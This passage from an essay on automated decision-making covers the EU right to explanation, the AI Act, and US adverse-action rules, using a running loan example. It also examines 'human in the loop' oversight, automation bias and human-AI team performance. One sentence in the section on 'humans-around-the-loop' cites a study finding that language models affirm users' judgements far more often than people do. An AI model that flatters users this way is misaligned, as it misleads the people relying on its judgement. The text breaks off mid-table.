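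Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The model's complexity doesn't excuse the organisation from explaining it. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough, which would tell people to what extent different data about them would have led to a different result. It left the Vienna court to decide whether this would be enough for CK.

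The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. If the agency's actual assessment of CK differed from the one it described to her, it has to explain the difference. By the same standard, a lender would have to check a language model's justification for refusing an applicant before passing it on, and would have to check feature attributions too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a card to such explanations that lists their limitations. For a SHAP value, the card might state which group of applicants the lender used for comparison.

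The right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing, which leaves a large gap. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. The rule doesn't apply as long as the employee isn't merely rubber-stamping the recommendation. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains why Dun & Bradstreet could not rely on the phone company having made the final decision. The Court had held in the earlier SCHUFA case that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it.

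### Two refusal letters

The following letter for the invented loan would probably meet the Court's test:

> We refused your application because of a score that a computer calculated. No member of staff reviewed the decision. The score used three facts about you: your income (38,000 euros) and your time in your present job (3 years), both from your application, and your missed payments (1), from the credit bureau. Income and time in the job raise the score, and missed payments lower it. You scored 360 points and needed 400. You would have qualified with no missed payments, with an income of 46,000 euros, or with 7 years in your job, if everything else had stayed the same. If any of these facts is wrong, or you disagree with the decision, you can reply to this letter, and a loan officer will look at your application again and can change the decision.

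This one would not:

> We assessed your application with a statistical model that weighs a range of personal and financial data. Unfortunately, your score did not reach the required level. We cannot provide further details because our scoring method is a trade secret.

The second letter doesn't identify the data or how the lender used them, so the applicant wouldn't know what to contest. A third version might contain only the formula and the three figures. The Court ruled out "complex" formulas, but this one needs only multiplication and addition, so the lender could argue that it is intelligible. That argument would be weak for applicants who aren't comfortable with equations, and the lender could easily add a sentence saying what would have changed the result.

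*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Edwards and Veale with the point that an accurate attribution may not be a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object. A letter stating that the missed payment contributed −30 points would be accurate if the comparison is with the average applicant, but it wouldn't tell the applicant that removing the missed payment would reverse the decision. The first letter is more useful because it gives the source of each fact, so an applicant who actually paid on time knows to write to the credit bureau.

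### Who owes what under the AI Act

The AI Act divides duties between the deployer and the provider, which develops or supplies the system. A lender that builds its own model is both. A formula with weights set by hand may not count as an AI system under the Act, but the GDPR applies to automated decisions whether or not they involve AI.

| | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
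| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | A high-risk system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions for use | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
| Article 50 | Provider | People who interact with the system or see its content | Notice that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious; machine-readable marks on generated content | 2 August 2026; for marks from systems already on the market, 2 December 2026 |
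| Article 50 | Deployer | People exposed to the system or its content | Notice of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation; labels on deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | Deployer | The person a decision affects | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on the wording, but with little effect before December 2027 |

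Article 50 probably won't help a loan applicant who fills in an ordinary form. Under the European Commission's guidelines, as summarised by Kowalski in *AI Act* (2026), the duty to give notice covers chatbots and AI hotlines but not a customer service employee who uses AI assistance. If the applicant applies through a chatbot, its provider must make sure they know it is a chatbot by the time the conversation starts. The Commission approved the content of these guidelines in July 2026, but according to its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), they apply only once it has formally adopted them in all EU languages.

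The high-risk duties were due in August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of them, including Article 13 and the rules on human oversight in Article 14. The law firm Cooley explains that the technical standards companies need to show compliance weren't ready. The Commission wanted to link the new dates to the arrival of the standards, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

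One of the unfinished standards, prEN 18229-2, covers transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* summarises it as containing terminology, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It may therefore settle what a supplier must include in the instructions for the lender, but it is less likely to settle what the lender must write to the applicant.

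At least on paper, Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, which *Article 113, EU AI Act* gives as the Act's general starting date. The new regulation postpones the other high-risk duties by delaying Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) likewise describes August 2026 as the start for all provisions that the amendment did not postpone.

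The right to an explanation under Article 86 may apply to almost nothing until December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already in use when those rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. On a literal reading, a lender that has used the same model since 2025 owes no explanation under Article 86 until it significantly redesigns the model. A court could disagree, since it would be odd to keep a right in force with almost nothing for it to apply to.

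According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, the provider's instructions under Article 13 are supposed to contain what the deployer needs for its explanation. If the right to an explanation already applies, deployers owe explanations sixteen months before providers have to supply that information. A lender buying a model today should require the information in the contract.

Once it takes full effect, Article 86's right to an explanation will cover cases that the GDPR leaves out, because it also applies when a person makes the decision based on the system's output, so a lender can't avoid it by adding a loan officer. Kowalski reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. However, Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive does so for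 automated credit assessments, so loan applicants may rely mostly on that directive, and job applicants on Article 86.

### Specific reasons in American credit law

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give applicants the reasons, or at least notice of their right to them, without waiting for a request. This applies whether a person or a model made the decision. A statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't specific enough, so the second letter above would also break American law.

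*Comment for 1002.9* is the official interpretation of the regulation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason because it sounds strange. For example, if the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice has to include it. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short.

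For the loan, "missed payments" and "time in current job" could therefore be enough. This is far less than the Court of Justice expects, since the applicant wouldn't learn how many years in the job would have been sufficient.

The interpretation also lets the lender choose the reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of either all applicants or those who only just passed. Compared with all applicants, as in the earlier SHAP example, this applicant lost most on missed payments and second most on years. Suppose the applicants who only just passed had averages of 41,000 euros, 4 years and 0.7 missed payments, for a score of 403. Compared with them, the applicant lost 18 points on missed payments, 15 on income and 10 on years. The second reason changes from years to income, and the regulator accepts both answers. American law thus requires the factors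 to be real but gives the lender some choice about which ones to put first.

The CFPB had explained how these rules apply to AI in two circulars. Under the 2022 circular, as summarised by the law firm Krieg DeVault, a lender can't excuse missing reasons by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The 2023 circular dealt with lenders who tick a reason on the CFPB's sample form even when it doesn't accurately describe why they refused credit. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

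The duty survives because, as the consumer law centre NCLC (2025) points out, the withdrawal didn't change the statutes, the regulations or their official interpretations. The official interpretation still requires reasons to describe the factors actually scored, which makes it hard for a lender to argue that it doesn't know what its model scored. Lenders and applicants no longer have a plain statement from the regulator that it would reject this excuse.

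States can add their own duties. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would require companies to give reasons for adverse decisions made with AI in areas such as lending, employment and housing. In 2025 it postponed the law's start to June 2026. Summaries of the law go out of date quickly, so a lender should check its current text and status.

### Unread notices, gaming and trade secrets

Hardly anybody reads these documents. This is a serious problem for general notices, which reach people when they want to get on with something else. It matters less for registers and system cards, because a few expert readers can act for everyone else, as campaigners did over the false Australian debt notices. A refusal letter has the best chance of being read, provided it is short, because it arrives just when people want to know what happened. I worry most about unread instructions for use, because a loan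 officer who hasn't read them can't explain the score.

Gaming is a narrower problem than lenders sometimes suggest. The first letter reveals that an income of 46,000 euros would have been enough, but an applicant who really earns that much is also better able to repay, and the lender can ask for payslips. Gaming is a danger when people can change an input without becoming better able to repay, as with the credit limits in Lipton's example. A lender that has to keep an input secret for this reason might do better to stop using it. Secrecy is easier to defend in fraud detection, where an explanation could show a criminal which transaction to make smaller next time.

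Dun & Bradstreet objected that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, and the objection has some force even for the invented loan. From the first letter, a competitor could work out that 8,000 euros of income and four years in a job are each worth 40 points, which gives away two of the formula's three weights. Leaving out the scores would hide the number of points, but the competitor could still work out that 2,000 euros is worth as much as one year. A competitor could learn much less about a large network from a single letter, but a good deal from thousands.

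According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores the Austrian expert had asked for. National law can't set a general rule excluding trade secrets from the right of access, as Austria's did.

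This prevents a company from refusing an explanation just by claiming a trade secret, but it leaves much of the work to the applicant, who has to complain before an authority or a court will look at anything. In CK's case, which concerned a contract for 10 euros a month, the first court ruling in her favour came in October 2019. More than five years later, the Court of Justice sent the case back to Vienna, where a court still had to decide what the agency must tell her.

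## Who is the human in the loop?

The refusal letter that would probably satisfy the Court of Justice ends by telling the applicant that they can reply and that a loan officer will then look at the application again. Many lenders would call that officer a human in the loop. They might also use the term for an officer who confirms every refusal before it goes out, or for a manager who reads a monthly report on the model. These people have very different powers over the applicant's loan.

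### Cockpits, weapons and training data

The loop was originally a circuit in a machine. In an underwater vehicle, for example, a sensor measures the depth, a controller compares it with the target, a motor corrects the difference and the sensor measures again. In 1978 the engineer Thomas Sheridan and two colleagues published a diagram that added a person to such a circuit, who could monitor the vehicle, operate it or reprogram it. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this may be one of the earliest drawings of its kind. *Inventing the Human-in-the-Loop* (O'Neill, 2023) traces the idea further back, from the "man-in-the-middle" of cybernetics, the study of control by feedback, through ergonomics to European law, where it became a safeguard against runaway automation, especially in welfare services.

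Aviation researchers gave the phrase another meaning. As autopilots took over more of the flying, pilots lost track of what the aircraft was doing. A 1995 paper by Endsley and Kiris described how badly people perform when they are "out of the loop". According to Wilson and colleagues, the loop in that paper was mainly one of information, so a pilot could be out of it while sitting at the controls. In everyday English, too, someone who asks a colleague to keep them in the loop wants news and doesn't normally expect to act on it.

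For weapons, the phrase concerns who authorises an attack. In May 2009 a US Air Force plan for drones predicted that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. The newsletter *Human In The Loop Required. Or was that On the Loop?* quotes the plan and notes that Human Rights Watch took up the wording three years later. People have also argued about what the loop includes. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted definitions of autonomous weapons to focus on how the weapons select and attack targets. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, object that this leaves out everyone who builds or uses a system that only recommends targets, even though its recommendations may lead to deaths.

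In machine learning, the human in the loop is often someone who labels examples for a program to learn from. The program selects the examples it classifies with the least confidence, a person labels them, and the program learns from the labels before selecting more. For example, the lender's staff might label entries in bank statements as rent or gambling. Wilson and colleagues accept that this is a real loop, because the labels go back into the model and change it. But the person labelling the data isn't checking a decision about anyone.

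All these people have some connection to an automated process, which was apparently enough for the phrase "human in the loop" to spread to all of them. It then spread to decisions like the loan, where it fits worst because an application goes in, a refusal comes out, and nothing has to return to the start. Someone who hears that a human is in the loop may still imagine a pilot with a hand on the controls, when the person is labelling data or receiving a report.

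### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) suggests defining people's roles by what would happen without them, rather than by where they stand in relation to a loop. A person is in the loop, and is called a gate, if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop, and is called a switch, if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override those decisions, or change the process itself.

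In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens ranked systems by how much authority the machine has. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6, it carries out the suggestion unless a person objects within a limited time. The levels are only one step apart on the scale, which obscures how much they differ in practice. If the loan officer is ill, refusals wait for approval at level 5, but at level 6 they all go out once the time to object has passed.

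This classification doesn't depend on how well people do the job. An officer who clicks "confirm" three hundred times a day without reading anything is still a gate, because no letter goes out without the click. An attentive officer who could stop a letter but never needs to is still a switch, because the same letters would have gone out without that attention. The attention still has value, since the officer would have caught a bad refusal.

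Baum and Laux then divide switches by timing. A *synchronous* overseer can intervene before a decision takes effect. An *asynchronous* one reviews decisions afterwards and changes how the system behaves in future, for example by having it retrained. An *anticipatory* one sets limits before the system acts. If the lender holds its letters until Friday so that an officer can review the week's batch, the review is still synchronous, because the decisions have not yet taken effect. Setting limits in advance counts as more than ordinary design only if the limits apply to a particular use of a live system and the person can revise them after seeing the results.

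The lender could organise its process in any of these ways:

| Version of the loan process | Position of the person | The application with 360 points |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal goes out until an officer confirms it | Gate | Waits until the officer decides |
| Refusals go out at 6 p.m. unless an officer stops them | Switch, during | Refused at 6 p.m. if nobody acts |
| Refusals go out at once; an officer reads a sample every month and can have the formula changed | Switch, after | Refused; any change comes too late for this decision |
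| Decisions go out at once; a manager has ruled that a missed payment may cost at most 20 points, and reviews the rule every quarter | Switch, in advance | Approved with 400 points, though nobody looked at it |

The last version is the only one in which the applicant gets the loan without anybody reading the file, so the person closest to an individual decision isn't always the one who can help most. But the manager's rule doesn't help when there is a mistake in one person's credit record.

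One person can hold several of these positions. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it. In an emergency it brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, so the driver can only adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand. Similarly, the health insurer pays high-scoring claims automatically and passes the rest to an employee, so a person reviews every claim before it is rejected, but nobody reviews the automatic approvals. The statement that a system has a human in the loop is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which decision the human is involved in.

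Some cases do not fit the scheme well. An officer who reopens a refusal after a complaint acts too late to be a synchronous switch, but the officer also changes a past decision, whereas asynchronous review is supposed to change future ones. It seems best to treat the appeal as a separate process in which the officer is a gate.

Read literally, the definition of a gate also counts a loan applicant as a human in the loop when the lender refuses them. The lender can't refuse a loan that nobody applied for, so the applicant makes a necessary contribution too. Baum and Laux could reply that the process begins only when the lender has the file, and they say that the classification depends on how one defines the process. But the lender will usually define it, and can choose a definition that makes its staff look important.

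### Thinking with the machine or through it

A judge and a surgeon are both gates, since nothing happens until they act, but they may differ in how they form their judgements. Baum and Laux call the relationship between person and machine *complementary* if the person could in principle have reached the same judgement by other means. A judge who reads a defendant's risk score still has the case file, the hearing and the law. The relationship is *hybrid* if the judgement depends on how the machine represents the situation. A surgeon who sees the boundaries of a tumour only because a computer draws them over the image could not have made the same judgement without the computer.

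A person who acts as a switch, able to override an AI system, can also be a hybrid whose judgement the system has shaped. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care doctor who can override an early-warning system but, after working with it for a long time, has come to recognise danger the way the system does. This is a problem because the doctor is supposed to notice when the system is wrong.

A loan officer could end up in the same situation. An officer who reads the file before seeing the score forms an independent view. If the screen already displays "missed payments: −60" whenever the officer opens a file, the officer still has access to the same facts, and so passes the test for a complementary relationship. After a few thousand files, though, this officer may have adopted the model's criteria for a risky borrower. Baum and Laux accept that the difference is a matter of degree and that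 researchers still need to work out how to measure it.

They also require a human overseer to be systematically prepared for the task and in a position to consciously monitor the process and intervene when necessary. The purpose of the oversight must be to reduce the AI system's risks substantially. An officer who confirms refusals without reading them meets none of these conditions. Baum and Laux go further and argue that the overseer is always a switch, because a person whose action the process needs is part of what somebody has to oversee.

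The same officer can hold both roles, but then has to judge a process they are helping to run. Familiarity with the work makes it harder to assess it critically. Baum and Laux suggest that the lender could have someone independent look for patterns across all the officers' decisions, or use software to flag where an officer's judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

Legal usage doesn't fit this scheme perfectly. Crootof and colleagues point out that the 2021 draft of the AI Act's article on human oversight already required two people to confirm a biometric identification before anyone acted on it, which makes both people gates. This doesn't refute Baum and Laux, because they say they are not trying to interpret the Act's own terms. But a lawyer and an engineer who both use the word "oversight" may have different arrangements in mind.

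### What is the person there to do?

Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop more broadly than Baum and Laux do, as anyone involved in a single decision made together with an algorithm. By this definition, the officer who can stop a letter before 6 p.m. also counts. They report that more than forty government policies require human involvement in algorithmic decisions, and complain that lawmakers rarely specify what the person is for. They list nine possible purposes, which the loan officer could serve as follows.

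| Purpose | What the loan officer would do |
|---|---|
| Correction | Notice that the missed payment belongs to somebody else |
| Resilience | Take over when the scoring system fails |
| Justification | Give the applicant reasons for the decision |
| Dignity | Treat the applicant as a person and not as a set of data |
| Accountability | Answer for the refusal |
| Stand-in | Be there as proof that the lender has done something about the risks |
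| Friction | Slow the process down, so that a faulty update can't refuse thousands of people overnight |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job that the lender might otherwise automate |
| Interface | Enter the applicant's details and translate the result into plain language |

The reason people most readily give for having a human in the loop is to correct the algorithm's mistakes. The algorithm may get a fact wrong, be biased, or apply a sensible general rule to a case it doesn't fit. For example, software may estimate the risk of an operation on the assumption that doctors can give the patient blood. If the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, a doctor has to adjust the estimate.

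A Michigan case suggests that human review can reduce errors but still leave a process unreliable. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so review may not explain the whole difference.

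One officer can't serve all nine purposes, because the purposes call for different powers. The officer must be able to change a refusal to correct it, but only needs to understand it to explain it honestly, and only needs to be present to take the blame for it.

Some purposes also conflict, as when friction slows a process that a good interface would make smoother. Crootof and colleagues think that having a person decide, even one who makes more mistakes than the model, might be worth it for the sake of dignity, but probably not just to have somebody to blame. An officer who spends the day defending refusals to angry applicants may also become reluctant to find that the refusals were wrong.

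Protecting jobs differs from the other purposes because it mainly benefits the officer. Crootof and colleagues observe that professions often present it as error correction, and they cite the American Medical Association, which prefers the term "augmented intelligence". The two aims can coincide, but if the real concern is mistakes, a better algorithm might be the cheaper solution.

A person in the loop often serves several purposes at once, and some combinations are natural. An officer who has studied a file well enough to correct it can usually explain it too. Crootof and colleagues therefore ask lawmakers to state the person's purpose, or at least to make organisations state it. Without a stated purpose, the lender can't tell whether the officer is doing well. If the purpose is to correct errors, the lender can count the errors corrected.

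### Who gets the job?

Discussions of the subject tend to feature experts such as judges, surgeons and intensive care doctors, who have years of training and, usually, the standing to disagree with a machine. Many of the people who review automated decisions have neither. Crootof and colleagues mention a clerk at a motor vehicle office who can only say that the computer won't allow anything else. A talk at DWeb Camp (2026), a technology gathering, describes a social worker with 200 open cases who checks an automated warning in under 30 seconds.

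Others are contractors. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, writes that companies which dismissed senior staff to pay for AI now hire some of them back, often at a higher rate, to supervise the software that replaced them. McClune also discusses the hundreds of contractors who grade answers for OpenAI. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that several of them had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. These contractors belong to the teaching tradition, since they help train a model and don't make decisions about customers. But their case is a warning for any review job with a lot of repetitive work, because the reviewer may secretly use AI to do it.

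The human in the loop is increasingly the person using the product. A Tesla driver must keep their hands on the wheel while the car steers. Companies that sell AI agents promise that users stay in control through approval prompts and pause buttons, according to the Internet Society's *The Limits of Human Oversight in the Age of AI Agents* (2026). The user usually has no training for this role and isn't paid for it.

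Nobody seems to know how common each of these arrangements is. McClune's opinion piece gives no count of rehired supervisors. Wilson and colleagues propose surveys and workplace observation to find out how often such people override a system and how they understand their role, which suggests that good figures don't yet exist.

### Who is left out?

Wilson and colleagues note that people rarely apply the phrase "human in the loop" to decision subjects. The DWeb Camp talk similarly complains that designers of systems that allocate housing and benefits build the loop for a caseworker and never for the person the decision affects most. A claimant may have a right to object but need a form, a printer, a notary and two weeks to exercise it.

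None of the four loan processes in the table gives the applicant a role, which wastes information. The applicant may be the only person who knows that the missed payment was the bank's mistake. Before refusing applicants, the lender could show them the data and give them a week to object. This might correct more errors than adding a second officer, who would read the same faulty record. It wouldn't help applicants who don't open the message or don't understand it, so the lender would still need staff to check the files.

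The phrase also draws attention away from people with more power than the reviewer, such as those who chose the training data, set the cut-off at 400 and decided how many files an officer must handle in an hour. Crootof and colleagues argue that no machine makes decisions without such people. They call their own definition misleading because it leaves these people out, but they adopted it because lawmakers think in these terms. Whether a system has a human in the loop depends on what the loop includes. Even an elevator has one if the loop includes choosing the floor, but not if it covers only the movement of the car.

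### Blame without control

In some cases the reviewer's main function may be to take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by shifting blame to the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over the system.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the filters that set off the accident. Less than two weeks later, a front-page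 headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error.

Thirty years later, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in control, and one of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. At one point the plane's angle was so extreme that the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

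Elish doesn't deny that the operators made serious mistakes in both cases, but argues that these received far more attention than the mistakes of the people who designed and managed the systems. Her argument also applies to the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled in self-driving mode. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver may have been watching a television show on her phone, so she too may have been partly to blame.

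Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press and the courts focused on the computer and its manufacturer. The fault had emerged slowly, and the technicians could not have known about it. Scapegoating therefore seems most likely after a sudden, public accident in which the operator could see that something was wrong. Scapegoating can also have legal consequences, which Elish's article doesn't cover. Crootof and colleagues describe a US destroyer, the *John McCain*, whose crew lost track of which station was steering because the display was too small to read easily. Ten sailors died in the collision that followed, and the Navy charged the captain with homicide. The Navy then committed almost half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system.

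A lender could make a scapegoat of its loan officer even over a wrongful refusal that gets no publicity. Suppose it expects the officer to confirm forty refusals an hour and later has to explain one that was based on another person's missed payment. The record will show who confirmed the refusal and when, but it may not show how quickly the officer was expected to work. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against this kind of scapegoating because failures are often outside the person's control and result from how the arrangement was designed.

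### Is the phrase worth keeping?

Wilson and colleagues think the phrase "human in the loop" does more harm than good. They call its misuse *humanwashing*, by analogy with companies that exaggerate how green they are. They test a claim by asking whether the person helps train the system or takes part in its decisions, what difference the person is supposed to make, and whether there is any evidence of that difference. If the person takes part in decisions without any evident effect, the claim is probably humanwashing.

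The law can make it profitable to claim that a human is in the loop. According to Crootof and colleagues, American companies can avoid a costly approval process for some medical software by designing the software to keep a doctor in the loop. This gives the companies a reason to include a doctor whether or not the doctor is effective.

Wilson and colleagues also object to the loop metaphor because it reduces a complicated arrangement to a position in, on or near a line. They would rather know who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect.

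In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) objects instead that both critics and regulators focus too much on one person and one machine. Professionals develop their expertise by dealing with other people. A loan officer, for example, learns what a suspicious file looks like by arguing about it with colleagues, and might stop consulting them once a high-confidence score appears on the screen. Banks also wants users to work with a system's developers, for example by helping to correct its data, and considers relations with the people affected by its decisions.

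Banks's evidence for this loss of contact is indirect. One study found that leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and that users preferred the models that affirmed them. This makes it plausible that professionals will grow less tolerant of criticism from colleagues, but the study was not about professionals who oversee AI. The proposal is still useful to a lender, which could give its officers an hour a week to discuss the cases where they disagreed with the model.

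A defender of the phrase has some good answers. People can understand it without a literal loop, and Baum and Laux have shown that it can have a precise meaning. Their definition is also easy to test, at least for a simple process, by sending the officer home and checking whether any refusals still go out. A gate gives a modest but real guarantee that nothing irreversible happens while nobody is there to approve it, which matters a great deal for a weapon. The pilots and the Uber driver were monitoring automation that ran by default, so they were switches. Their accidents are better evidence against relying on people on the loop than against requiring somebody's approval.

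A defender of the phrase "human in the loop" can also point out that replacing it wouldn't stop exaggeration, because a company that misuses it could just as easily misuse "human oversight".

These answers work for people who use "human in the loop" as Baum and Laux do, but hardly any applicant will know their definition. Even used precisely, the phrase doesn't specify whether the officer reads the file, has time to think or may disagree with the score. The lender could instead write, "A loan officer reads your application before we refuse it, and can approve it." That is only a few words longer than "our process has a human in the loop", and an applicant who doubts it can ask for the officer's notes.

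## Do people catch the system's mistakes, and do explanations help them?

A loan officer who can stop a refusal protects applicants only by noticing when the refusal is wrong. Researchers have tested this kind of review with doctors, students and thousands of online volunteers. People catch some of an AI system's mistakes, but they also accept wrong answers they would not have given on their own. Most explanations in these experiments made people more willing to accept the system's output, whether or not it was right. The main exceptions were explanations that let people check the output quickly.

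A reviewer can err by following the system's output when it is wrong (overreliance) or rejecting it when it is right (underreliance). For example, an officer who confirms a refusal that rests on somebody else's missed payment is overrelying. The goal is to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance. The number of refusals an officer overturns is a poor measure of how well the officer is doing, because an officer can avoid underreliance just by confirming every refusal, or overreliance by overturning them all.

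### Why reviewers miss mistakes

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Suppose the loan file contains a bank statement showing that the "missed" payment arrived on time. The system recommends refusal, and the officer confirms it without opening the statement. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in medical diagnosis, reports that doctors reading mammograms became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

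Teaching people about AI may not be enough to prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that researchers in Pakistan ran in the summer of 2025. They compared doctors who got error-free advice from a language model with doctors whose advice contained mistakes. All the doctors had training in AI, but according to Sánchez, the mistakes still misled those who received them.

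*Anchoring* also affects officers who do read the file. People tend to start from the first suggestion they see and look for evidence that supports it. An officer who has already seen "refuse" may see three years in a job as short, when they might otherwise have called it steady.

Attention also fades when mistakes are rare. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 article by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described this problem in factories and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask the same people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events effectively for more than about half an hour. If one refusal in 200 is wrong and an officer reviews 40 a day, the officer will see about one mistake a week. A more accurate model would make watching even harder because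 mistakes would be rarer.

Her other irony is that operators who no longer do a task themselves get worse at it, yet they have to take over when something unusual has happened and the task is harder than normal. Sánchez cites some recent evidence from colonoscopy, in a study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have changed too.

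People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice, or never asking for it. A British trial gave doctors an AI stethoscope that can detect heart failure, irregular rhythms and valve disease. The trial covered 205 general practices with more than 1.5 million registered patients, according to Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*. Doctors who used the device as intended found these conditions faster and more often. But providing it did not significantly increase heart failure diagnoses overall, because many doctors didn't use it consistently, according to Health Tech World's *AI stethoscope detects serious heart conditions faster in primary care, study finds* (2026).

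Doctors can also gain almost nothing from an accurate system. Sánchez describes a trial of open-ended diagnosis in which doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. Following its answers would have raised the doctors' scores, so underreliance was probably a larger problem than overreliance.

### Are people and AI better together?

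Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, of the AI alone and of the two together, and many of them tested several versions of the task, which gave 370 comparisons. The researchers expressed each comparison as an effect size called Hedges' g:

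g = (average result of people with AI − average result of the baseline) / standard deviation

with a small correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how much results typically vary. If it is 10 points on a test, a g of −0.23 means that people with AI scored 2.3 points lower than the baseline.

People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, an organisation interested only in the measured results would have done better using only the stronger of the two.

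The average combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI alone was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research team found both results by running the same experiment on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

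Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. That would explain the results on the bird task, where people presumably recognised many of the AI's mistakes, and on the hotel review task, where they had little basis for overruling it.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations showed a performance loss when people chose between fixed options, as a loan officer does (g = −0.27). They seemed to show a gain when people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), although that gain could be due to chance. Neither explanations nor showing how confident the AI was made a significant difference.

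These experiments can't determine whether a lender should employ reviewers. A lender may want an officer for dignity or accountability, and average accuracy measures neither. An average can also hide rare but gross mistakes, such as a refusal based on another person's record, which an officer may catch by phoning the applicant and getting information that the model couldn't have. But if the model predicts defaults better than the officers do, the evidence gives no reason to expect that letting officers overrule it at will would make the lender's predictions more accurate.

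Most of the experiments in that analysis did not involve generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) has since introduced a system in which AI agents search for new experiments that do, extract the results and update the averages. The version of 26 October 2026 shows much the same pattern.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
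| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
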